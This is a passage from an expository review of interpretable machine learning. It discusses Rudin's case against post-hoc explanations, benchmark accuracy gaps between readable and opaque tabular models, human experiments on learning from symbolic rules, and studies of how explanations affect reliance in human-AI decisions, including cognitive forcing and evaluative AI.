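Even an imitation that always matches a model's outputs may misrepresent how the model produces them. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a formula could use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS had calculated from the other two. The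 formula was not a faithful explanation of COMPAS, whether or not COMPAS is fair.

Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer, but it may not show how the network used them. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the evidence that it is a husky and one for the evidence that it is a flute, and they look almost the same.

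The argument that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong applies to explanations that imitate a whole model, but a statement about a single case can be true without reproducing the model. For example, a bank can check the claim "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt" by running the model again with that change. Rudin objects that there may be many such changes, and that the bank does not know which would be easiest for this applicant. That makes the explanation less useful, but not false. The argument also does not apply to Anthropic's tracing of Claude's arithmetic, because the researchers examined the network's own computation instead of fitting a second model to its outputs.

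The argument does apply to rules that researchers extract from a trained network. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviews 273 studies that combined deep networks with symbols, 79 of which extracted rules or similar structures after training. Extracted rules may look just like MYCIN's, but they only approximate the network's conclusions, whereas MYCIN reached its conclusions by applying its rules. The review found that researchers evaluated such extraction methods inconsistently and seldom tested them with people.

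Rudin also points out that COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error ($1 - 0.99^{130}$). With the three inputs of the CORELS list, only about 3% of forms would. Rudin adds that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to allow for this themselves, but some may not know that the score leaves it out, and it is hard to adjust a score without knowing how much each factor contributed.

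Rudin suggests that governments could ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

### Predicting arrests

In Rudin's best-known example, the three-rule list predicts arrests in Broward County about as well as COMPAS. COMPAS is easy to match, because experts designed it by hand. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020), which Rudin co-wrote, sets a harder test by comparing readable models with opaque ones trained on the same data. It uses 1,956 records from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky. In each place, the models predicted six kinds of reoffending over six months and over two years, for a total of twelve tasks.

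The best readable model and the best opaque one differed in AUC by 0.002 to 0.026 in Florida and by 0.004 to 0.015 in Kentucky. Several of the learned models were more accurate than COMPAS. These results are much stronger evidence about learned models than the match between COMPAS and the three-rule list.

Additive models did best overall among the readable ones. An additive model has a separate curve for each feature, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and adds up the results. The most widely used kind, the explainable boosting machine, also includes a few charts for pairs of features. A person can inspect every curve, but there may be dozens, with no short chain of steps to follow. Simpler models lost more accuracy. Single decision trees came last in Florida. In Kentucky, the learned points tables did worse than the other readable models, and on one task a points table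 the courts already used beat them slightly.

Wang and colleagues note that a points table makes it easier to take outside information into account. If past drug arrests add four points, for instance, a court might subtract three for someone who has completed drug treatment. This is a simple form of advice, although whoever chooses the three has no data to show it is right.

### Many models that fit equally well

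Rudin offers a hypothesis about why simple models so often do well. For a limited set of data, there are usually many models whose accuracy is close to the best. Statisticians call them the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model. Very different learning methods often perform about equally well on the same table, which supports the hypothesis. Predicting arrests seems a likely case, since arrests depend on many things that no record contains. Even the best model makes many mistakes, so simpler ones can come close.

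The same theory implies that a learned model's reasons are less meaningful. Two rule lists that each misclassify 35% of people could disagree about as many as 70% of them. One list might give a defendant a clear and faithful reason for its conclusion, while an equally accurate list would have reached the opposite one. MYCIN's experts could say that they believed their rules, but a learned rule may be there only because the program happened to choose that list. Rudin also warns that the features in such models need not be causes. But she sees an advantage in having many equally accurate models, because a specialist can choose the one that makes the most sense.

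### Images, speech and free text

Readable rules need features that mean something to people. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. A rule that tests whether one of them exceeds a threshold means nothing to a person, and it may fail if the subject moves slightly to the left. Recorded speech has the same problem. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on images, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that decision trees cannot outperform networks when a dataset is very large and its features are poorly defined. Rules over raw images or sound clearly lose a lot of accuracy, though there is no agreed figure for the loss.

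Rudin's solution for images is to build some readability into the network. A group that included Rudin trained one to identify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might match the head to a typical clay-colored sparrow's head, match the throat and feathers to other typical parts, and then add up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. The explanation is faithful as far as it goes, because the network's answer is actually based on these comparisons. But a viewer cannot see why the network rates two heads as similar. The Covid X-ray system had the same limitation.

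Readable models can use text if someone first turns it into features such as word counts. Ustun and Rudin's table for detecting spam adds points for dollar signs and the words "remove" and "free", and subtracts them for "HP" and "George". It had an AUC of 0.928 on a collection of 4,601 emails. The last two words work because the emails that weren't spam came from staff at Hewlett-Packard, one of them named George. Anyone who reads the table can see that it would suit few other inboxes, a flaw that would be harder to spot in an opaque model. Word counts also discard the order of the words, so "approve the loan, do not refuse it" and "refuse the loan, do not approve it" have the same counts.

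Even when every feature has a clear meaning, a set of rules can grow too large for anyone to read. Rudin answers that each explanation can still be short. If a bank has hundreds of grounds for refusing a loan, it needs to show an applicant only one that applies. That is a faithful reason for the refusal, but it does not tell the applicant how to get a loan, because none of the other grounds can apply either. It is also little help to an auditor who needs to understand the whole set.

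Another approach uses readable rules for some cases and passes the rest to an opaque model. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) compares trees of this kind with similar rule lists. When both passed on the same share of cases, their accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points on the four largest datasets. The choice between a list and a tree therefore seems to matter little. With either, people whose cases go to the opaque model get no readable reasons.

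### How large is the loss on tables?

Much of the data behind decisions about loans, diagnoses and benefits comes in tables whose columns have clear meanings. On such data, the loss of accuracy from using readable rules ranges from almost nothing to a substantial amount. The broadest evidence is a public leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks, with between 500 and 250,000 training rows each.

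TabArena rates models with the Elo system, which also ranks chess players. A standard random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, has a rating of 1,000, and a model rated 400 points above another should beat it on 91% of datasets. Elo does not show how large the wins are, so the leaderboard has a second measure, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than the given model's. A score of 0% would mean that no other model ever did better. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print the standings in a report dated 31 October 2026. These are four of the 99 entries:

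| Model | Elo | Possible error reduction, all 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| Explainable boosting machine (additive) | 1,254 | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

Classification means choosing a category, and regression means predicting a quantity such as a price. Boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, were the usual choice for tables when Rudin wrote. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels without further training.

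The additive model is nearly as accurate as boosted trees on classification but falls further behind on regression. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports the same pattern for its own readable model, which equalled or beat boosted trees on 6 of 10 classification datasets but only 3 of 14 regression datasets. Rudin notes that researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so such results need some caution.

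Foundation models have made the gap much wider. Based on the Elo ratings, Kumo-Tabular should beat the additive model on about 98% of datasets. The 20.6% reduction in error gives a clearer idea of the typical margin. If the additive model had an AUC of 0.900, the best model would reach about 0.921. That difference could matter a great deal in screening for a disease but very little in choosing whom to send a catalogue. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes a newer leaderboard with 109 entries, on which a version of a rival model, LimiX-2, has overtaken Kumo-Tabular and leads it by 27 points.

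On some tables, though, a readable model loses almost no accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared models that predict heart disease from survey answers. The explainable boosting machine, which is readable, scored 0.8430, boosted trees 0.8439 and a foundation model 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The readable model took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, and the foundation model took about 19 minutes.

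Some researchers are trying to make foundation models easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes the last step so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes from the training rows. The modified model was about as accurate as other foundation models on 55 datasets. A doctor could see which past patients a prediction relied on, and how heavily, but an opaque network still determines which patients count as similar.

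Readable models also help people find errors in the data, a benefit that a leaderboard doesn't measure because it keeps the data fixed. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the learning methods differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the records and correcting them.

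The accuracy loss on current benchmarks is unknown for the models most like the symbolic systems in earlier sections. TabArena includes no rule lists, single decision trees or points tables, and its best explainable boosting machine combines many fitted versions, which makes it harder to read than a single one. Cheng and colleagues report results from a second benchmark, BeyondArena, which has 142 datasets and 41 entries, but its only readable models are linear. Some of its tests use later periods or groups absent from the training data. This is closer to how people use these models, and Wang and colleagues found that models trained in Florida or Kentucky tended to do worse in the other state. Neither benchmark covers data about relations between things, such as readers, books and reservations, where inductive logic programming should have the greatest advantage.

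## Do people understand what a symbolic system teaches them?

A learned rule can be short and accurate and still be no use to the person who reads it. Donald Michie, who proposed the human window, thought researchers should judge learning programs on this too. In 1988 he set out three criteria:

- *Weak.* The program's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- *Strong.* The program also states what it has learned in symbolic form.
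- *Ultra-strong.* The program also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then does better than someone who has studied only the data.

Boosted trees and tabular foundation models meet the weak criterion. CORELS and inductive logic programming meet the strong one. Researchers have to run an experiment with people to show that a program meets the ultra-strong criterion, and nobody reported one for almost thirty years, mainly because researchers had no agreed way to measure how well a person understands a rule. *Ultra-strong machine learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure and used it in two experiments.

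### Measuring understanding

The measure is based on reading tests for schoolchildren, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it. A program's comprehensibility is the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after they have studied the program briefly and can no longer see it. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, used this to define the *explanatory effect* of a set of learned rules. Two groups study the same examples, but only one of them also gets an explanation based on the rules:

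$$\text{explanatory effect} = \text{explained group's score} - \text{self-taught group's score}$$

If the explained group gets 80% of new cases right and the self-taught group gets 65%, the effect is 15 percentage points. A negative effect means the explanation did harm. The self-taught group is essential because people learn a good deal from examples alone, and without that group researchers would attribute all of that learning to the explanation.

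### Names and family trees

In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues examined what makes a short logic program easy to understand. They tested 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had passed at least one course in Prolog. Each student studied programs for four family relationships, with the name of the relationship replaced by the letter p. Put into English, one version of "grandparent" reads:

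- X is a p of Y if X is a p1 of somebody who is a p1 of Y.
- X is a p1 of Y if X is the father of Y.
- X is a p1 of Y if X is the mother of Y.

The last two lines define p1, which means "parent", and the first line makes X a parent of one of Y's parents. Some students saw "father" and "mother", as here, while others saw the meaningless names q1 and q2, with two-letter codes for the people. Each student had the helper concept p1 in two of the four programs. The other two programs listed every combination of mothers and fathers separately, which takes eight rules for "great-grandparent" instead of three.

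The students answered seven questions about each relationship, such as whether p holds between Bill and Bob. The page with the first question showed the rules again, so the test was closer to an open-book exam than the definition of comprehensibility suggests.

Students who saw familiar words scored higher on all four problems, although the difference was clearly significant only for "grandfather" (p = 0.03). There was a more consistent gap between students who could name the hidden relationship and those who gave it a wrong name:

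| Relationship | Right name: students | Right name: mean score out of 7 | Wrong name: students | Wrong name: mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

All four gaps were significant (p < 0.001), but they do not show that naming a relationship improves understanding. The researchers asked some students to name each relationship before answering the questions, and this made no general difference to their scores. More likely, students who understood the rules could both name and apply them.

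The wrong names were often too narrow, such as "grandfather" for "grandparent". Students who gave wrong names for "grandparent" still averaged five right answers out of seven, so a person can apply a rule correctly in most cases while misunderstanding what it means.

The helper concept made less difference than the researchers expected. It came closest to a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.09) with "great-grandparent", where it saves five rules, but only among students who saw meaningless names and named the relationship last. Adding a concept to shorten a program may not help readers much if they then have to work out what the concept means.

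"Ancestor" was the hardest problem, probably because its definition refers to itself: an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor. But it always came last, so some students may have been tired.

### Rules that students could not find

In the second experiment, 43 students from the same university, again with a good background in Prolog, imagined working in a chemistry laboratory. They saw 21 observations of two reactions, q1 and q2, each of which turned one substance into another. They also saw ten test results about which pairs of substances were "exothermic", meaning that getting from one to the other releases heat or light.

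In the fictitious chemistry, a pair of substances was exothermic if two reactions in a row, each of kind q1 or q2, led from the first substance to the second. This definition has the same structure as the grandparent relationship. Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, had learned it as four rules, one for each combination of q1 and q2.

Twenty-two students first tried to find the rules themselves. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and only one was right. Some of the other answers were too narrow. One student's rule covered a q2 reaction followed by a q1 reaction but missed the other three combinations. People make similar mistakes on visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), about a fifth of the wrong answers that the researchers could reproduce with a program came from rules that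 fitted only some of the examples.

The students then saw Metagol's rules and took a second test of the same kind. The other 21 students did an unrelated task first and saw the rules without having looked for them. Leaving out the student who had found the rules, the scores were:

| Group | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Tried to find the rules, tested before seeing them | 1.76 |
| The same students, tested after seeing them | 5.24 |
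| Saw the rules without looking for them first | 4.33 |

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the difference between the two groups after both had seen the rules was not (p = 0.119). The explanatory effect, which compares students who saw the rules straight away with those who had only the examples, was 2.57 points. Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. They conclude that some rules are hard for people to discover but easy to apply once someone states them.

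The gain may overstate how much the students learned. Five of the seven questions offered "true", "false" and "don't know", and the other two were multiple choice. Someone who guessed on every question instead of choosing "don't know" would have scored about 3. The students averaged 1.76 before they saw the rules, which suggests that many declined to answer, so part of the gain may reflect a greater willingness to try. The rules were also a complete definition written in Prolog, which the students had studied, and a reader who did not know the language might have learned nothing from them.

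### A game in which explanations did harm

Ai and colleagues next tested whether learned rules could teach people to play a game. They began with noughts and crosses, but trials with university students, German schoolchildren and online workers showed no consistent effect. Most of the adults already played well, and the researchers thought the explanations had overwhelmed the children.

They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories spread over three islands. A player wins by holding all of one island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people notice the resemblance.

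A program learned how the first player can win. Its rules rely on the idea of a pair, which means that a player holds two territories of a winning set and the third is still free:

- *To win in one move,* complete a set.
- *To win in two moves,* make two pairs at once and leave the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
- *To win in three moves,* make exactly one pair. The opponent has to block it, and you then make two pairs at once.

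Participants chose moves in 15 positions, practised on nine and were then tested on rotated or reflected versions of the first 15. During practice, everyone found out which of two moves was right. The group given explanations also saw why, in words and pictures based on the rules, and how the wrong move would have failed.

The researchers recruited 90 online workers and analysed the 58 whose first scores were near the average, 29 in each group. Explanations made no significant difference to how well people played positions that could be won in one move. They helped with positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028). On positions that took three moves to win, the two groups started level, but the group given explanations did worse after training (p = 0.005).

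A parallel trial with students at the University of Bamberg was too small to settle anything, since its analysis included only two self-taught students.

### The cognitive window

To account for this pattern, Ai and colleagues proposed a *cognitive window*, a more exact version of Michie's human window. An explanation has to fall within two limits:

1. *Size.* If there are too many possible programs of the same size and kind for a person to search through, the explanation does harm.
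2. *Effort.* If applying the rule takes at least as much mental work as solving the problem without it, the explanation does not help.

The size limit is the conjecture mentioned earlier, which puts the number of possible programs with *n* rules at $m^n p^{(1+j)n}$. The game had four templates (*m*), two named relations (*p*) and at most two conditions in each rule (*j*). People's descriptions of their strategies suggested that online workers could manage about two rules, which give 1,024 possible programs, and the Bamberg students about four, which give about a million. The full strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules, which give about 34 billion. The researchers suggest that people learned only part of this strategy and that this misled them.

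Effort is measured as the number of symbols a person would have to keep in mind. A board with nine cells counts as 10, one for each cell and one for the board. Working out a single move counts as 34, with 12 for the question, 21 for the question with its answer filled in, and 1 for reaching an answer. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because a player would look for a completed set anyway. The rule for winning in two moves does save effort, because counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply.

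The effort limit fits the results well, but the exact size limit has less support. The researchers estimated it from the same trial it was supposed to explain, so it needs a test with new people and new rules. The harm could also have occurred because people who had learned to make two pairs at once looked for such a move before one was available.

### Teaching the parts first

If a long rule overloads people, it may help to teach its parts separately. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* tested this by asking people to put fruit in order of weight, using a balance that compared two pieces at a time. One lesson covered merging two sorted rows into one. Another covered sorting a jumbled row, which a person can do by merging short rows into longer ones.

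The researchers recruited 124 online workers and analysed results from the 79 whose scores on a pattern-reasoning test were close to the average. About half learned merging first and the rest learned sorting first. In each group, some people also saw explanations of merging based on rules that a program had learned.

People who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either skill. The cognitive window predicts no effect for merging, because the explained rules gave people no shortcut. However, each group had only about 20 people, so the trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

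The researchers also looked for changes in strategy by comparing the order in which people weighed the fruit with standard sorting algorithms. One of these is quicksort, which splits a row into items lighter and heavier than a chosen one, then sorts each part. Of the 20 people who learned merging first and saw explanations, 7 used something like quicksort at least once in practice, and 13 did in the test. Their quicksort-like answers scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for their other answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order.

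The researchers concluded that the explanations had helped people adopt an efficient strategy, but the evidence is weak. Practice had four questions and the test had eight, so people had twice as many chances to use any given strategy at least once. People who learned sorting first and saw no explanations also changed their approach, moving towards insertion sort, which puts items one at a time into their places in a growing row. Their insertion sort answers scored 0.88, compared with 0.64 for their other answers.

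### What language models rated highly

In the game and sorting trials, researchers wrote templates by hand to turn the learned rules into explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues tried to automate this step in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025). They wanted to teach people how to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test comes closest to dividing the possible faults in half.

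An inductive logic programming system learned this strategy as a series of five programs. Two language models trained on code translated the programs into English, and a third model combined their versions into one explanation. Three models then scored the explanations for qualities including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, and rated them above the handwritten templates from the earlier trials.

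The researchers read the top-scoring quarter of the explanations themselves before choosing which to use. For one lesson, other high-scoring explanations did not account for how the circuit was connected and would have taught people the wrong method.

The human trial recruited 150 people and kept 144. Of these, 40 taught themselves, 62 received the model-written explanations and 42 received short ones written by experts. After three lessons on circuits, everyone answered 15 questions. Five were on circuits, five on blocked water pipes and five on finding a number in an ordered list, and the halving strategy works for all three types.

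The score for each answer depended on how much information the chosen test would provide. If a test separates a share *p* of the possible faults from the rest, the information in bits is:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If there are eight possible faults, a test that splits them into two groups of four gives 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test always got a score of 1.

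The planned analysis found no significant difference between the three groups on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). A follow-up analysis covered only the 56 people who had done best on their first question. On circuits, those given expert-written explanations scored 1.08 standard deviations higher than the self-taught (p = 0.046) and 0.97 higher than those given model-written explanations (p = 0.038). Those given model-written explanations did not do significantly better than the self-taught (p = 0.75).

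This advantage of a whole standard deviation is large but uncertain. The researchers found it only after the planned analysis had failed, and if the strong starters were spread evenly, the self-taught and expert-written groups each had only about 16 of them. The first question also seems to have come after the lessons, so the explanations may have affected who counted as a strong starter.

The texts suggest why the judges' ratings were a poor guide. For the lesson on choosing a test, the expert used 38 words to tell readers to note the sizes of the two groups that each test would create and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The model-written version gives the same advice in more than 300 words. It also introduces four named tools, including a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", which readers have to learn before they can follow the steps. Judges who score depth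 and detail will tend to reward this, though it makes the lesson harder to follow. The models date from early 2025 or before, and stronger ones might write better explanations, but researchers would still need to check the ratings against what people learn.

People's own ratings can be just as unhelpful, as they were in the experiment on flowers, mushrooms and cacti.

### From puzzles to professional work

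Some of these findings probably apply to professionals. Physicians and engineers also have limited working memory, so a seven-part rule may overload them unless they already know some of the parts. They are likely to find a rule easier to use if it is written in familiar terms, which would give them an advantage over students trying to work out what q1 means. This supports Michie's view that a program should share its users' concepts.

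*Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022) comes a little closer to everyday decisions. The researchers used a program to discover good decision strategies and gave them to people as step-by-step instructions in ordinary language. People understood these instructions more easily than the decision aids the researchers had produced with an earlier method.

The trials are a poor guide to other parts of professional work. The rules they used were always correct, and every question had a right answer that followed from those rules. Someone who applied the rules mechanically would have scored as well as someone who understood why they worked. A physician using MYCIN's tetracycline rule needs to know when to break it, and none of the trials measured that.

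People also took the tests soon after the lessons, so the results do not show how much they would remember a month later. In the game and sorting trials, the researchers left out people who started unusually well or badly, so the results are harder to apply to experts.

The trials provide some evidence that people can learn from a symbolic system, especially when its rules are short and save them effort. None of the trials compared symbolic rules with explanations of an opaque model, so they cannot show that people learn more from a symbolic system than from an opaque model with a good post-hoc explanation.

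## Do explanations lead to better decisions?

Even someone who understands exactly how a system reached its answer may be no better at deciding whether to accept it. The students who learned Metagol's rules could rely on them completely, but people using a system at work have to allow for it being wrong. An explanation improves their decisions only if it changes which recommendations they accept.

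Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and a model 90%. Their errors are independent, so the person does no worse than usual on the cases that the model gets wrong. When the person rejects the model's advice, they use their own answer. If they accept 90% of the advice, right or wrong, the pair is right 89% of the time, slightly less often than the model alone. If they accept 90% of the right advice but only 60% of the wrong advice, the figure is 91.4%, which is better than either could do alone. For someone who accepts a share *a* of the right advice and *b* of the wrong advice, the pair's accuracy is:

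$$0.9\,[a + 0.8(1-a)] + 0.1 \times 0.8(1-b) = 0.80 + 0.18a - 0.08b$$

When *a* and *b* are equal, the pair's accuracy can never exceed 90%, so the pair beats the model only if the person can tell good advice from bad. An explanation that makes all advice more convincing may lower accuracy. If it raises acceptance of right advice from 90% to 95% and of wrong advice from 60% to 80%, accuracy falls from 91.4% to 90.7%.

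### People and AI together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

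The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments that shared the same design, an AI system classified photographs of birds with 73% accuracy, people managed 81%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the AI's accuracy was also 73%, but people managed only 55%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

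Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well pairs of people and AI did. The comparison is crude because it sets experiments with explanations against experiments without them and treats all kinds of explanation as one. The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. Systems now outperform people at many more tasks, so more of today's decisions are probably of the kind where the pairs did worse than the AI alone. Where law or ethics requires a person to decide, though, the gain over people working alone is more relevant.

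### Readable models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of readability alone in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that added up weighted features. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same for everyone.

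People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow it any more closely when doing so would have helped. In the first experiment, the formula priced two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who could not.

The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they gave some participants a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. This is a serious finding for anyone who expects a readable model to be safer, because Rudin's case for such models depends partly on people noticing what the model has left out, and showing them the model made that harder here.

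A weighted formula is readable, but it isn't a chain of rules. Most experiments on reliance use explanations that are even further from symbolic reasoning, typically showing participants how much each input contributed to an opaque model's output. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of the field, lists a few experiments that used sets of if-then rules or paths through a decision tree.

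Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) ran the clearest test of rules as explanations in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They asked 300 online workers to judge 50 people each. Half the workers judged whether each person had a high income, and half judged whether each defendant had reoffended within two years. In each half, a third of the workers had no help, a third saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an "anchor", a rule that determines the prediction regardless of the person's other details.

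When people predicted incomes, which the model got right about 84% of the time, both kinds of help made them more accurate. But people who saw the rules as well as the prediction did not do significantly better than people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.28). When people predicted reoffending, which the model got right about 69% of the time, neither kind of help made a significant difference. Of the 100 people who saw only predictions, 10 were more accurate than the model, compared with 4 of the 100 who also saw rules.

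With 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. It also tested only post-hoc rules for opaque models. No human experiment in this section tested whether people do better with the trace of a system that reasons by rules.

Some explanations do help. In *ADESSE*, Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a game in which a neural network advises a taxi driver where to go next. Their explanation combined a map of demand, arrows for the best move from each square and a short list of the factors behind the forecast. Players who saw it earned more and chose faster than players who saw a standard explanation, which used a separate map for every input. This comparison shows that a well-designed explanation can work better than a cluttered one, but not how much either helps beyond the advice itself.

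### Making people think first

In the third apartment experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model. Those who were then shown the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than people shown the weights in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people who had already looked at an apartment were more likely to have noticed its layout. However, comparing separate experiments gives weaker evidence than assigning people at random.

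Designs that make people think before they see a recommendation are called cognitive forcing. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, describe four of them:

- People see the recommendation only if they ask for it.
- They give an answer first and may then revise it.
- They wait 30 seconds for the recommendation.
- They see the explanation but never the recommendation.

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reviews experiments by Zana Buçinca, Krzysztof Gajos and colleagues on such designs. The designs slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked them least. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) cites a more favourable result for the fourth design. People who saw only the explanation made better decisions and learned more.

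Thinking first can also make people too reluctant to change their minds. In studies that Le and colleagues cite, radiologists who read an X-ray before seeing the AI's opinion used its advice less, even though the AI was more accurate. In the formula above, this design lowers *b*, the acceptance of wrong advice, but it may also lower *a*.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller, a computer scientist, objects that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation. He compares two friends who give advice, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what you should do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. She does the same for any other option you suggest, but never recommends one.

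Miller calls a system that works like Prudence *evaluative AI*. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three plausible diagnoses out of seven possible ones, without ranking them. The doctor picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma. The tool then lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, its scarring and its occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour). The doctor can then examine another diagnosis in the same way.

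The argument is that experts already decide like this. They use intuition to pick a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each. A recommendation interrupts this process and makes them also decide whether to trust the machine. Miller makes the same complaint about Rudin's readable models, because someone who can read a model still has to work out what it implies about the alternatives.

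He intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that evidence takes more effort to weigh.

### Testing evaluative AI

To test the idea, Le and colleagues needed a way to put a number on evidence. They used the *weight of evidence*, which compares how often a feature *x* occurs when a hypothesis *h* is true with how often it occurs when it is false:

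$$\text{weight} = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose that 60% of expensive houses are well built, compared with 20% of other houses. Good construction has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. If 10% of expensive houses are old, compared with 40% of the others, age has a weight of log 0.25, or about −1.4. An old, well-built house has a total weight of about −0.3, which is slight evidence against a high price.

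The researchers asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price and to say how likely each answer was. They chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. They scored people's answers with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score |
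|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
| Evidence about all three prices, with no prediction | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

Evaluative AI, in the last row, had the best Brier score and greatly reduced overreliance without taking longer. The cognitive forcing design in the middle row did badly because people had trouble interpreting evidence without knowing which price it was about.

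The benefit of evaluative AI depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model were right for 90% of houses and people behaved as they did here, they would choose the right price at most 73% of the time with evaluative AI and at least 74% of the time with a recommendation. People with evaluative AI would lose more accuracy by rejecting right predictions than they gained by rejecting wrong ones. People might behave differently with a better model, but an experiment in which half the advice is wrong favors any method that reduces reliance on it.

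Evidence can also mislead. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price. In a second experiment with 95 people, everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium, but the price was actually high.

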